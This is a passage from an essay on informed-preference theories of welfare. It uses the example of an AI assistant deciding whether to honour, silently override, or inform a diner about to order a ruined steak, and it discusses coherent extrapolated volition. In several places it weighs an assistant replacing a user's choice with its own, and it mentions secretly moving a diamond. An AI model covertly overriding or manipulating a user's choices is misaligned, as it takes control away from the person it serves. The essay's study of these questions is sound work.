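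Critics have mostly replied that Sobel demands too much precision. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, points out that the argument works only if the evaluator must never make a mistake. If mistakes are allowed, the evaluator can have gaps in its knowledge and still be useful. One reader of that post compares Alice, who spends her only day of life reading a good book, with Bob, who spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. Nobody needs amnesia to see that Alice's day was better. Gwern also describes two replies from student theses. Stephen Campbell would have the informed self compare lives in pairs and accept a rough ranking, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa argues that knowing the facts about a life may be enough to evaluate it, without having experienced it.

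These replies work well for anyone who treats informed preferences as an estimate of a person's good. They help less if the informed self's verdict is what *makes* a life good, because there would then be no independent fact for the informed self to get wrong. Someone who holds that view could still say that some pairs of lives have no definite ranking, which seems acceptable for the lives of a goatherd and a conductor.

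Sobel's argument doesn't apply to the diner's choice between salmon and steak, because he has eaten good salmon and bad steak before and can compare them from memory. It would matter if he asked the assistant to choose him a career or a religion.

### Why the actual person should listen

In "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), Connie Rosati shares Sobel's doubts about whether full information is possible, but her more distinctive argument is about the informed self's authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review, she starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. If something is good for a woman because her informed self would want it for her, then learning this should matter to her at least somewhat. But the woman may reply that the informed person isn't really her, because absorbing so much information would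 change her character and could even give her traits she now finds repugnant.

Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals about what sort of person to be are part of her motivation, so a theory that starts from her motivation can take them into account. This answer helps less if becoming fully informed replaces those ideals, and a lifetime's experience of every possible life would probably replace many of them.

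According to Shemmer, Rosati also concedes that the informed viewpoint can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made someone look for a better viewpoint in the first place. The diner's concern is to eat well. If the waiter told him about the cook, he would have the same appetite and the same opinion of steak thirty seconds later, so it would be odd for him to call his informed self a stranger. He might doubt the waiter, but then he would be disputing the evidence rather than the identity of the informed person.

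Don Loeb's "Full-Information Theories of Individual Good" (1995) similarly argues that a fully informed counterpart would be so unlike the actual person that it is hard to see how the counterpart's motives, even his motives on the person's behalf, could be relevant to the person's good. Loeb adds that learning enough might take several lifetimes. Again, this objection applies to the man who has tried every cuisine.

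Another of Loeb's objections does apply to the diner. Brandt limited relevant information to the science of a person's own day, and Loeb thinks this makes the person's good depend implausibly on the date. A traveller in 1800 who drank from a well that carried cholera could have reviewed all the science of the time and still wanted the water, even though it would have made her ill. The same limit would make the diner's good depend on how widely the news about the cook had spread. If only the waiter and the assistant know, the diner may still want steak after reviewing all the publicly available evidence, and his wish would then pass Brandt's test. Loeb seems to be right that this is an odd way to judge what is good for the diner, though it is a more natural way to judge whether he has reasoned well.

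Zhuang's objection also depends on the difference between means and ends. David, miserable in a foreign country, is about to listen to dull news on the radio, though there is a music festival near his flat. Zhuang asks whether David's idealised self would want him to go. If observers can answer only by first knowing that music is good for David, the theory seems circular. If they answer from his present love of music, his good depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If they answer from a love of music he would acquire later, it is unclear why that love should matter to a man who feels nothing for music now. Zhuang limits the argument to things that are good in themselves. Lonnie's clear liquids are only a means to health, and the diner's salmon only a means to a decent meal, so neither case raises the problem.

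### Why correct desires at all

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch raises an objection that applies even to the smallest correction. Putting a fresh battery in a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a slow watch could not be wrong and there would be no point in repairing it. Enoch argues that theories like Railton's face the same problem. On these theories, a person's desires make things good for her, so there seems to be no reason to improve her desires first.

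Sobel, who had attacked full information in 1994, defended idealisation against Enoch in 2009. He argues that information gives a person an accurate understanding of what an option would be like. Similarly, a company that wants to know which ice cream someone likes best will have her clear her palate between flavours, so that other tastes don't affect her reaction. The testers don't need to think that one flavour is the correct answer. Sobel also remarks that a theorist who wanted to rig the results would be unlikely to choose an idealisation whose results are so hard to discover.

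This is a good reply in the kitchen case. The diner wanted a certain kind of steak, and the one he would get is not of that kind. When the assistant takes this into account, it is checking which dish satisfies his desire rather than improving the desire.

Some philosophers conclude that a theory of well-being can do without idealisation. Mark Murphy's "The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory" (1999) relies on the desires people actually have, not those of a hypothetical informed self. Chris Heathwood has defended a related view, on which satisfying an ill-informed desire can benefit a person but may frustrate her other, weightier desires. Shemmer mentions someone who wants a very strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. On Heathwood's view, taking it is bad for her on the whole because it satisfies one desire but then thwarts her desires to be healthy, to work and to see her friends,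 and this explanation doesn't need an informed self.

The diner's case is simpler still. He wants a good meal for its own sake and steak only as a means to one, so the ruined steak satisfies none of his intrinsic desires. Even if only actual intrinsic desires matter, then, Murphy and Heathwood can agree with Railton that salmon would be better for him.

Defenders of actual desires and defenders of idealised desires have more to disagree about when a person would come to like something she doesn't yet want. Defenders of actual desires can say that pineapple benefits her because she will want its taste while she is eating it. Bykvist argues similarly in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that we should judge a life by how the person feels about it while leading it, and ignore how she would have felt had she never led it. On this view, an assistant could recommend the pineapple without asking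 what an idealised version of her would want. The view leaves open whether the assistant should spend a dozen dinners training the diner to love frogs' legs.

### How much information is enough

*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) defends theories that base welfare on informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and considered judgement about their options, even if they don't know everything. These fall between actual preferences, which people happen to have, and ideal preferences, which they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Fumagalli maintains that the objections of Sobel, Rosati and Loeb damage only the theories that appeal to ideal preferences. Murphy had already suggested in 1999 that a more modest requirement might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms.

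Fumagalli also answers the objection from Infante and colleagues that correcting preferences assumes an inner rational agent. A theorist can state what information a preference must reflect without supposing that a perfectly rational being inside the person already holds that preference. For instance, the theorist can work out the diner's corrected order using only his existing tastes and a fact about tonight's cook.

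Other critics, including Richard Kraut and Daniel Hausman, say that discovering what people would prefer with good information is different from discovering what is good for them. Fumagalli replies partly that satisfying well-informed preferences tends to bring people better results. This seems to show that such preferences are good evidence of welfare, which is less than he sets out to prove but enough for an assistant. Hausman and Michael McPherson hold that people's preferences are reliable signs of what is good for them when they are seeking their own benefit and are good judges of it, and a diner who is wrong about the kitchen is temporarily a poor judge of whether the steak would be good for him.

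The modest correction has one weakness that the full version avoids. Suppose the salmon has gone off, the assistant doesn't know, and eating it would be worth −20 to the diner. The assistant corrects his belief about the kitchen, replaces a steak worth 0 with the salmon, and makes him ill. He had two false beliefs, and he would have been better off if the assistant had corrected neither. A fully informed self would have advised him against both dishes.

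The assistant cannot know everything, so in practice it should use all that it does know and allow for what it doesn't. A cook who ruins every steak may well be careless with fish, so the assistant should lower its estimate of the salmon. If its probabilities are accurate, taking account of more evidence will improve the diner's meals on average, although it will sometimes spoil one. But an assistant that corrects only the mistaken belief it notices, and ignores related evidence, may not improve the meals, even on average.

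A person's informed choice is not always the one that is best for her. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, asks whether someone would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or have an important boost to her career. She might choose the forest, fully aware of what she would give up. Similarly, if the diner knows that the steak is bad but orders it because the meat comes from a friend's struggling farm, his choice is informed even though the salmon is the better dinner. Sobel suggests letting the informed person decide which of her concerns others should promote for her sake. On that principle, the assistant should order the steak, because the diner has no false belief to correct.

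### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) brought the full version into the discussion of AI. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted to say what a very powerful and reliably controlled system should be built to do. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is there. It is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

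Yudkowsky then goes much further, proposing an AI that would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had developed further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed, which is what "coherent" refers to. If Fred wants to kill Steve, for example, the AI might predict that Fred would be horrified by this wish once his hatred had faded, and so leave it out of his volition. Unlike in the diamond example, where learning the diamond's location would change Fred's mind, no single fact about the world would do so here.

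Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, the person would readily agree after hearing the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need a long education first, and at a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible. The diner's salmon is a short-distance case, and the advice of his well-travelled counterpart could be a medium-distance one.

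Muehlhauser and Williamson examined whether Sobel's 1994 objections apply to this proposal. They note that Railton was defining a person's good, while Yudkowsky wanted a way for a machine to discover it well enough. The method can therefore work despite some errors that would make a definition wrong. But it still has to handle extrapolated selves who disagree, and if some lives can be judged only by living them, it seems to need something like Sobel's amnesia.

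Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest borrowing an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and simulating a parliament of possible selves, who would vote and trade with one another. This gives conflicting selves a way to reach a decision, and no member has to live more than one life, so the problems with amnesia don't arise. It does less to answer Sobel's worry that superior selves would think the actual person better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson also admit that no member would know enough to compare all the lives, and that if most possible lives would drive a person insane, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be insane.

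Yudkowsky replied in the comments. He thought the "better off dead" verdict might come from the human habit of judging a situation as a loss or gain relative to what one is used to, and that a well-made extrapolation would remove this habit. He also denied that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he did not want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. This is persuasive about heroin, but it means somebody must decide which experiences improve a person's judgement and which corrupt it. Yudkowsky accepted that he had moved Sobel's problem into the design of the extrapolation and had not solved it.

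In a separate comment on the same article, Yudkowsky described a much smaller operation. A person is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. If an AI can separate what he values from what he believes, it can replace his belief about the glass with its own knowledge, rerun its model of his decision and find that he wants water. The same calculation gives the diner salmon, and none of Sobel's four objections applies to it.

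Yudkowsky was cautious about acting on the larger extrapolations, and thought distant future selves should have more power to stop something than to demand it. If they would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand, an AI might prevent people from destroying cheesecakes but should not fill everyone's life with them. Arbital's later account of the proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, calls it far too hard a goal for the first advanced AI.

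Even in the case of the boxes, knowing what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was did not settle how to help him. Yudkowsky's options include advising Fred to ask for box B, opening both boxes in front of him, handing him box B, secretly moving the diamond into box A, and letting him make his own mistake so that he learns to be more careful. When one person helps another, he thought, extrapolation should stop at the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision.

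## The case for setting aside only choices that misread the available information

An assistant that corrects every false belief will sometimes overrule people who reasoned well but were unlucky. Bernheim and several co-authors have developed a narrower rule, under which a person's choice counts as a guide to what is good for them unless it rests on a misreading of information they had. By this rule, the diner who overlooked the wholesaler's note should get salmon, while the one who drew a sensible conclusion from the frogs' legs but was in a bad restaurant should apparently get his steak.

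### Living with choices that conflict

Bernheim and Rangel describe each choice situation as a pair, (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is what Bernheim later calls a frame, a feature of the situation that may change what someone picks but that a planner treats as irrelevant to how good the outcome is. Suppose Norman has to order his lunch a week ahead. He might choose a salad if he orders at one o'clock, when he has just eaten, and a sandwich if he orders at four, when he is hungry. X is the same both times, and only d differs.

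The analyst then decides which occasions to learn from, and these make up the welfare-relevant domain. Someone who thinks hunger impairs Norman's judgement could leave out the four o'clock occasion. Someone else might reply that a hungry man has a better idea of what he will want at lunch. If neither can produce evidence, both occasions stay in the domain.

Within the domain, option x beats option y if the person never picks y when x is available. Bernheim and Rangel call this the unambiguous choice relation and write it x P* y. If C(X, d) stands for whatever the person picks, then

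x P* y if y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in the domain where X contains both x and y

Neither Norman's salad nor his sandwich beats the other. But if he never orders the liver when either is available, both beat the liver, so a colleague who orders for him at least knows to avoid it.

The same reasoning works with money. Bernheim gives the example of someone who would accept $3 for an object in one frame but wants $5 in another. He concludes only that owning the object is worth between $3 and $5 to this person, without looking for a true price. Supplying it for $2 would leave the person better off and charging $6 would leave them worse off, but the choices don't show which would happen at $4. Bernheim therefore doesn't need the inner rational agent that Infante and colleagues object to. He shares some of their doubts, since he thinks people often weigh their reasons only when they have to choose,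 and may weigh them differently the next time.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never goes round in a circle, even when it is built from conflicting choices. Suppose a woman picks an apple over a pear, a pear over a banana and a banana over an apple. These choices alone don't show which fruit is best for her. But Bernheim and Rangel require the domain to include a choice from all three at once. If she then picks the apple, she has taken it when a banana was available, so P* no longer ranks the banana above the apple and the circle is broken. They also prove that any relation drawing finer distinctions than P* would sometimes condemn a choice inside the domain.

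### Bernheim's test for a mistake

Since P* never overrules a choice inside the domain, an analyst can correct someone only by leaving a choice out. This requires a way to identify mistakes, but economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, and then infer those preferences from choices that aren't mistakes. In 2016 Bernheim proposed a two-part test that avoids this circularity. First, the choice must involve a characterization failure, meaning that the person misread the information available to them. Second, there must be another available option that the person would pick in a setting without that failure.

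Norma, who took the yellow box of pears because she thought it contained bananas, meets both conditions. She had looked inside the boxes earlier, so she had the information but misremembered it. That alone wouldn't make the yellow box a mistake, since she might like pears even better than apples, but she would take the red box if she looked inside again. (For someone saving for retirement, the equivalent of looking again might be a session with a neutral adviser.) A planner choosing for Norma should therefore take the red box. The planner doesn't need to know that she expected bananas, only that she had forgotten the pears and would have switched if she had remembered them.

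Norma's own remarks can provide evidence that she misread the available information. If she opens the yellow box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may simply have changed her mind. But if she says she had forgotten about the pears, she has identified her mistake.

The test does not set aside what Bernheim calls direct judgements, which concern things people care about for their own sake. Norma's preference for apples over pears is one. Her choice between closed boxes is an indirect judgement, because a box matters to her only for what it contains. Bernheim argues that behavioural economists have given good reasons to doubt some indirect judgements but none to doubt direct ones. If Norma knows what apples and pears are like and prefers apples, an analyst who thinks she should prefer pears merely disagrees with her about what makes a good life. One could object that she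 wants fruit only for the satisfaction it brings, which would make even her choice of an apple indirect. Bernheim answers that she has eaten enough of both to know what satisfaction to expect.

The diner's order is an indirect judgement too, since he wants steak as a means to a good dinner. A value learner could apply the rule to him by putting the probabilities that his information supports, *B(s)*, into the usual sum:

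Σₛ B(s) × u(x, s)

If the diner has only the frogs' legs on the menu to go on, *B* for a good kitchen is 0.8. If the wholesaler's note is also available to him, *B* is 0.4, whether or not he has read it. The waiter's private warning to the assistant does not change *B*, because the diner never heard it.

Information can be available to someone who hasn't taken it in. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a man who picks one option after hearing the alternatives described, and another when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, they would trust the choice he made after listening and discard the other, since working out which options he thought he had is usually too difficult. Their best-known example is the American visitor to Britain who knows that traffic comes from the right, but looks left out of habit and steps in front of a bus. Bernheim would pull him back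 without asking, and expects the man would thank him.

### Whether a menu is a frame

If the frogs' legs are only a frame, they have no bearing on how good the diner's meal will be. Bernheim and Rangel suggest testing whether a feature is a frame by checking whether it still applies when someone else chooses. A red car is still red when a planner picks it, so a planner who has to give someone a red or a green car can ask which one that person would choose. But when the planner chooses, the person isn't choosing at any time, so the time of their choice no longer applies. Bernheim and Rangel therefore treat colour as part of the option and the time of choosing as a frame.

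By this test the menu is a frame, because once the assistant places the order, the diner is no longer choosing from a long menu or a short one. (If he also cares about what he personally turns down, his choices may not be able to guide the assistant at all. Bernheim and Taubinsky call this the non-comparability problem.) Strictly speaking, frogs' legs that he could order also enlarge X. But suppose the waiter says that they have sold out. The diner can now have only salmon or steak, as with the short menu. He still orders steak, because a kitchen that normally cooks frogs' legs is probably a good one. If the options are dishes, they are the same as before, but his choice has changed. Neither dish ranks above the other, so the assistant could defend ordering either.

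Bernheim and Rangel accept this sort of ambiguity elsewhere. They describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. In their view, either strawberry or nothing could be the best choice from the thirty. That verdict is sensible for someone who may have been overwhelmed, but less sensible for the diner, whose reasons explain both of his orders.

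But they also define X by the objective information available to the chooser. Under this definition, having frogs' legs on the menu does change X, because a steak with an 80% chance of good cooking is a different option from one with a 23% chance. The diner's choices no longer conflict, and the assistant should order steak when frogs' legs are on the menu.

An assistant that has spoken to the waiter could also describe the options as salmon and a ruined steak. The diner would pick salmon from that pair whatever else was on the menu, so the assistant should order salmon. The right order therefore depends on what the analyst takes "steak" to mean. Bernheim and Rangel expect analysts to draw the line between options and frames in different places, and say that their method will then show where they disagree. It does so here, but it doesn't settle which dish the assistant should order.

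Observers can easily describe a choice in terms that the chooser wouldn't recognise. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a person who receives two candidates' files in a pile and takes candidate A's, which is on top. An observer would conclude that this person prefers A, but the person has ignored the files' contents and likes the top of the pile. An assistant that records "prefers steak to salmon" could be making a similar mistake about the diner.

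The same two economists, Salant and Rubinstein (2008), define a frame in a way that suits menus better. In *(A, f)*, a frame is observable information that affects a choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives. A casino table on the front of a holiday catalogue could be a frame. They warn against applying the idea to information that is relevant. For example, a matchmaker who picks one man for one woman and a different man for another is not showing a framing effect, because who suits whom depends on both people.

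On this definition, the frogs' legs on the menu are not a frame when they are evidence about the kitchen. If the wholesaler's note shows that every restaurant in the street serves them, they are irrelevant, and a diner who is still impressed by them is responding to a frame. So the analyst must know what the diner's information supports before deciding whether the menu is a frame.

Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, compare the two definitions and object to treating frames as fixed features of a situation that don't matter for welfare. They count beliefs, moods and aspirations as frames, and point out that people's actions can change them. In their model, a person who ignores this effect can settle into a poor choice. The diner could do the same. If he distrusts short menus and always orders salmon from them, he never learns that some of those kitchens cook steak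 well, so he keeps distrusting them. An analyst who looked only at how he ranks the dishes would miss the harm this belief does him over the years.

### Careful and careless diners

Bernheim's test gives a clear answer about each diner if "available" means available to him. If the diner who has only the frogs' legs to go on gets a ruined steak, that is bad luck and not a characterization failure. For the diner who overlooks the note, ordering steak is a mistake under both parts of the test, because he would have ordered salmon if he had read it.

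The table compares two assistants that both know how good the kitchen is. One applies the test strictly, using only the diner's information, and the other uses what it knows:

| What the diner had to go on | Kitchen | Characterization failure | Strict assistant serves | Assistant using its own knowledge serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs' legs | Good | No | Steak, worth 10 | Steak, worth 10 |
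| Frogs' legs | Bad | No | Steak, worth 0 | Salmon, worth 5 |
| Frogs' legs and an overlooked note | Good | Yes | Salmon, worth 5 | Steak, worth 10 |
| Frogs' legs and an overlooked note | Bad | Yes | Salmon, worth 5 | Salmon, worth 5 |

The test gives its strangest result for the careless diner in the good restaurant. He chose the better dish, the steak, for a bad reason. His order fails the test because he would have ordered salmon if he had read the note. The strict assistant therefore takes the steak away because he reasoned badly, even though it knows the steak will be excellent. It is hard to see how this respects him or does him any good.

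The rule makes much more sense when nobody knows how good tonight's cooking is. Steak is worth 4 on average to diners who overlook the note, so switching them all to salmon gains 1 per dinner. Steak is worth 8 on average to diners for whom the frogs' legs are real evidence, so switching them would lose 3. An economist who can't inspect the kitchens does best by correcting only the careless diners.

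Bernheim designed the method for situations like this. In one of his examples, Norma has just taken a physics test and will pay $60 for a security that pays $100 if she has passed. No one can measure her true chance of passing. But she remembers passing 70% of her earlier science tests when she actually passed 90%, and once reminded of this she will pay $80. If she turned the security down at $70 because of her bad memory, Bernheim counts her loss as $10. He can calculate this without knowing whether she passed, which is a real advantage for a policy analyst. An assistant that has spoken to the waiter, like someone who has already seen Norma's marked test, knows more than the method requires.

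### When the planner knows more than the chooser

Bernheim and Taubinsky give no explicit rule for a planner in this position, and their discussion offers support for both sides. They would exclude a choice from the welfare-relevant domain only if it is an identifiable mistake, and they define a mistake by the information available to the decision maker. By that standard, the diner misled by good evidence has made no mistake, which supports honouring his order for steak.

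Other parts of their discussion favour the salmon. They count misunderstanding how actions lead to outcomes as a characterization failure. The misled diner does misunderstand this in the ordinary sense, since he expects a good dinner from an order that will bring him a bad one. They also list incorrect beliefs about a food's calories or a product's energy efficiency among the biases that a tax might correct, without distinguishing buyers who ignored the right figures from buyers who never had them. And they describe a method that uses doctors' choices to estimate what patients would sensibly choose, although doctors know many things their patients haven't been told.

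Bernheim and Taubinsky's parable about Norman and a flood comes closer to the assistant's problem. The government takes $100 from Norman in tax and spends it on families who have lost their homes. He would gladly give $100 for this, but he never hears about the flood and assumes the money was wasted. Bernheim and Taubinsky think that whether the policy benefits him should depend on whether he would want the government to meet such needs even when he is unaware of them. The diner could likewise have a view about whether an assistant should act on facts he hasn't heard. Many people who let an assistant order for them would probably want it to, but the parable doesn't help with someone who has never thought about it.

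Bernheim and Taubinsky also say that a planner should ask what the person would choose if offered the same alternatives. An assistant that knows about the cook can offer only salmon or a ruined steak, and the diner would choose salmon. This seems the most natural reading for an assistant that places the order itself, and it avoids the absurdity of taking a good steak away from a careless diner. But it also removes most of the difference between Bernheim's rule and the policy of serving the informed choice, because any false belief could justify a correction once the assistant knew better. Anyone who wants to keep the narrower rule must explain why the assistant should ignore what it knows. Since ignoring the waiter won't improve the diner's dinner, the explanation would probably have to be his authority over his own order.

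Even the strict reading has an unclear boundary. The wholesaler's note was on the menu, but a hygiene report on the council's website is also available to anyone with a phone. If failing to look it up counts as misreading the available information, much ordinary ignorance does too. Bernheim and Rangel mention narrow attention, failures of memory, bad forecasts and learning from experience more slowly than the information would allow. These mostly concern information that has already reached the person, which suggests failing to check the website doesn't count. A note in tiny print on the back of the menu would be harder to classify.

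### Who has to prove the mistake

Bernheim is much clearer on the burden of proof. In his view, a choice stands until someone produces evidence that it rests on a misunderstanding, and a conflict between two choices is not enough. He makes this point against a study by Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft, which found that shoppers buy less when the posted price includes sales tax than when the shop adds the tax at the till. The shopper pays the same total either way, so the tax display is a frame. Chetty, Looney and Kroft treat purchases at tax-inclusive prices as showing what shoppers want, and the extra purchases at prices posted without tax as errors.

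Bernheim considers this a legitimate approach but thinks the three economists assert the mistake without proving it. If people weigh things differently in different settings, both choices could be sound. Perhaps shoppers think harder about what else they could do with their money when a label reminds them that some of it will go to the government. The case for a mistake would be stronger if shoppers didn't know about the tax, but the study's own survey of people leaving the shop found that they did. The economists would still need evidence that shoppers who know about the tax fail to think of it unless the label includes it.

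Bernheim holds his own work to this standard. In his compound-interest experiment with Ambuehl and Lusardi, people valued the same future payment under two descriptions. A gap between a person's two valuations showed only that the description mattered. To justify setting one valuation aside, the researchers separately tested whether the person understood compound interest.

His alternative explanation of the tax study is possible, but inattention seems more likely. Bernheim and Taubinsky cite later work in which many consumers responded too little to sales taxes even though they could calculate the full price correctly. Bad arithmetic is therefore not the main problem, and shoppers who can do the sum may not bother to do it at the shelf. This isn't proof, and it is reasonable to ask for more evidence before changing a tax that millions of people pay.

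A value learner might instead give each explanation a probability and weigh them accordingly when it acts. Bernheim and Taubinsky consider a similar approach for economists and reply that nobody has an objective way to obtain the probabilities. Treating a person's unusual choices as mistakes also fails if confusing situations are more common than clear ones. Suppose the diner eats every week in the street that the wholesaler supplies, usually misses the note and orders steak. On the one evening when he reads it, he orders salmon. A learner that treated the salmon order as the mistake would wrongly infer that he prefers steak.

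So the diner's switch from salmon to steak does not by itself show that he made an error. The assistant would need to find out whether he had missed the note, and Bernheim recommends asking people factual questions with checkable answers. An assistant that can ask the diner what the note says could also read it to him.

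## The case for informing the person and letting them choose again

An assistant that knows tonight's cook is ruining the steaks could tell the diner before placing the order. He would then choose again, and the assistant would bring him whatever he asked for. It would neither follow an order it thinks is misinformed nor replace it with its own guess at a better one. One of Yudkowsky's options, advising Fred to ask for the other box, is the same kind of help.

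This policy appeals to people on both sides of the earlier arguments. The diner still chooses his own meal, as Sugden would want, but no longer has to choose under a false belief. He can also tell the assistant if he has just seen two good steaks go past, and the assistant may then learn that the cook has gone home, which it wouldn't find out if it quietly brought him salmon.

### The neutral adviser

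Bernheim gives an example of how to inform someone well. Norman knows little about personal finance and, left to himself, would save nothing for retirement. If the government ran advertisements showing happy retirees on cruise ships, he would save 10% of his income. But the advertisements don't explain how saving now affects his income later, so he misunderstands his options in both cases. Bernheim then imagines Norman working through the decision with an expert who explains what each savings rate would lead to and takes care not to recommend or discourage any of them. Norman shows that he understands, and chooses 8%.

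Bernheim would respect the 8%, because it is the only one of these choices free of characterization failure. Ideally everyone would have a session like Norman's. If that costs too much, Bernheim would accept the advertisements as second best, because Norman, once counselled, would choose 10% over nothing if those were his only options. Even a government that can't provide the session can therefore use it as a standard for judging cruder methods. Likewise, an assistant that cannot reach the diner could try to predict what he would order after hearing about the cook.

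*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, counts correcting a misinformed user as a form of support, because such a user may be acting against their own goals. In the test, a simulated user sends a dense paragraph that contains one false claim and no request. A good assistant points out the falsehood anyway. The test doesn't measure whether people choose better after being corrected.

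A person can also apply a fact to later choices. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a novice cook who is about to microwave an egg in its shell. An assistant that tells him to use a pot prevents one explosion. If it explains that pressure builds up inside sealed food, he will also know to pierce a potato before microwaving it. The same applies to the diner who keeps missing the wholesaler's note. If the assistant reads him the note once, he can order for himself, whereas if it silently corrects his orders, he will still be impressed by frogs' legs in every restaurant in the street.

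### Leaving, overriding and informing

An assistant has most reason to ask when it is unsure of the diner's tastes. Suppose it knows that the kitchen is bad and sees him order steak. With probability *r*, he simply likes steak, and would get a utility of 8 from it and 5 from salmon however good the kitchen is. Otherwise, he ordered it because he wrongly thinks the kitchen is good, and he will get 0 from the steak but would get 5 from the salmon. Interrupting him lowers his utility by *c* in either case.

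If the assistant leaves the order alone, his dinner is worth 8*r* on average. If it overrides him, his dinner is worth 5. If it informs him, the steak lover keeps his 8 and the misinformed diner switches and gets 5, and both pay *c*. Compared with leaving the order alone, then:

Gain from overriding = 5(1 − r) − 3r

Gain from informing = 5(1 − r) − c

Both policies help the misinformed diner, which accounts for the 5(1 − *r*). But overriding also deprives the steak lover of a good dinner, while informing interrupts everyone.

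| Chance that he simply likes steak (*r*) | Gain from overriding | Gain from informing | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 4.5 − c | Inform if c is below 0.3, otherwise override |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 − c | Inform if c is below 1.5, otherwise override |
| 0.625 | 0 | 1.875 − c | Inform if c is below 1.875, otherwise override or leave |
| 0.9 | −2.2 | 0.5 − c | Inform if c is below 0.5, otherwise leave |

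In general, informing the diner is the best policy when *c* is below both 3*r* and 5(1 − *r*). It is most useful at *r* = 0.625, where the other two policies are equally good. When the assistant is nearly sure what the diner would say, even a small interruption may not be worthwhile.

The assistant can also reuse one answer on later evenings. If *r* is 0.5 and *c* is 2, overriding the diner gains 1 tonight and informing him gains only 0.5. But suppose he will face the same choice ten times, and the assistant can tell from his answer tonight which kind of diner he is. Asking once and then acting on the answer gains 25 − 2 = 23 over the ten evenings, while overriding him every time gains 10. This assumes that his tastes and the kitchen don't change, and that he is happy for the assistant to stop asking.

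The arithmetic also holds only if the diner understands the message, believes it and reacts only to its information about the food. If only a fraction *q* of misinformed diners understand and believe it, the gain from informing falls to 5*q*(1 − *r*) − *c*. With *r* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.5, informing beats overriding only if *q* is above 0.6. If the message is so alarming that everyone switches to salmon, including the steak lovers, informing has the same result as overriding but also interrupts the diners.

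### Lessons that people learned and did not use

Financial education offers good evidence on these assumptions, because researchers can compare what people know with what they choose. *Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, 2021) reports two experiments using the method Sugden criticised, in which people value the same investment twice, once when it is described by its interest rate and once when it is described by its payout. The researchers used the gap between the two valuations to measure how much a person could lose by misunderstanding compound interest.

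In the 2014 experiment, some participants watched a lesson on compound interest taken from a popular investment guide, and a control group watched one on index funds. Those who had the compound interest lesson averaged 68% on a test of the subject, against 39% in the control group. They also valued each future dollar from an investment at 73 cents, against 59 cents in the control group. Most people underestimate compounding, so the higher valuation could be an improvement. But the average gap between the two valuations was 22.9 cents per dollar with the lesson and 24.4 without it, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

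The lesson had raised valuations even among people who would otherwise have valued the investments correctly or too highly. To find out why, the researchers showed other participants only parts of it. One group learned the rule of 72, which estimates how many periods money takes to double by dividing 72 by the percentage interest rate. They did almost as well on the test as people who had the whole lesson, but their valuations hardly changed. Another group heard stories of small investments that became fortunes, and a remark attributed to Einstein that compound interest is the most powerful force in the universe. They learned much less but raised their valuations at least as much as people who had the whole lesson. It seems that the full lesson taught people how to do the calculation, but the stories and the Einstein remark led them to raise their valuations.

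Oddly, the group that heard mainly the stories had an average gap of 19.8 cents, smaller than the control group's. About 60% of untaught participants undervalued the investments, so raising everyone's valuations could help more people than it hurt. The cruise-ship advertisements helped Norman in the same way, but this works only if the person influencing others knows which way most of them are wrong.

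In 2018 the researchers added practice questions with individual feedback. Test scores and valuations rose by about as much as before, but this time the average gap fell by about 28%, from 25.7 to 18.6 cents. Valuations rose only among people who would have set them too low. The participants differed somewhat from those of 2014, but Ambuehl and colleagues found that this did not explain the better result. When Bernheim described the project in 2016, he could report only that people had learned more without choosing better. The later experiment suggests that the problem was the teaching method.

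News about a cook is much easier to use than a lesson on compound interest, since the diner only has to imagine eating the steak. For a pension or an insurance policy, an assistant would probably do better to work through an example with the person and correct their mistakes. It would not be enough for the person to say "yes" when asked if they understand.

### Light bulbs and informed buyers

Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, studied something very close to informing people and letting them choose again. In an online experiment with real purchases, Americans chose between incandescent and compact fluorescent bulbs at a range of prices. A fluorescent bulb cost more but saved about $5 a year, mostly in electricity. The researchers then told a randomly selected group about these costs, and everyone chose again. The information raised the fluorescent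 bulbs' market share by about 12 percentage points at ordinary prices. People had been willing to pay an average of $2.90 more for the fluorescent bulbs than for the incandescents, and the information increased that amount by $2.30.

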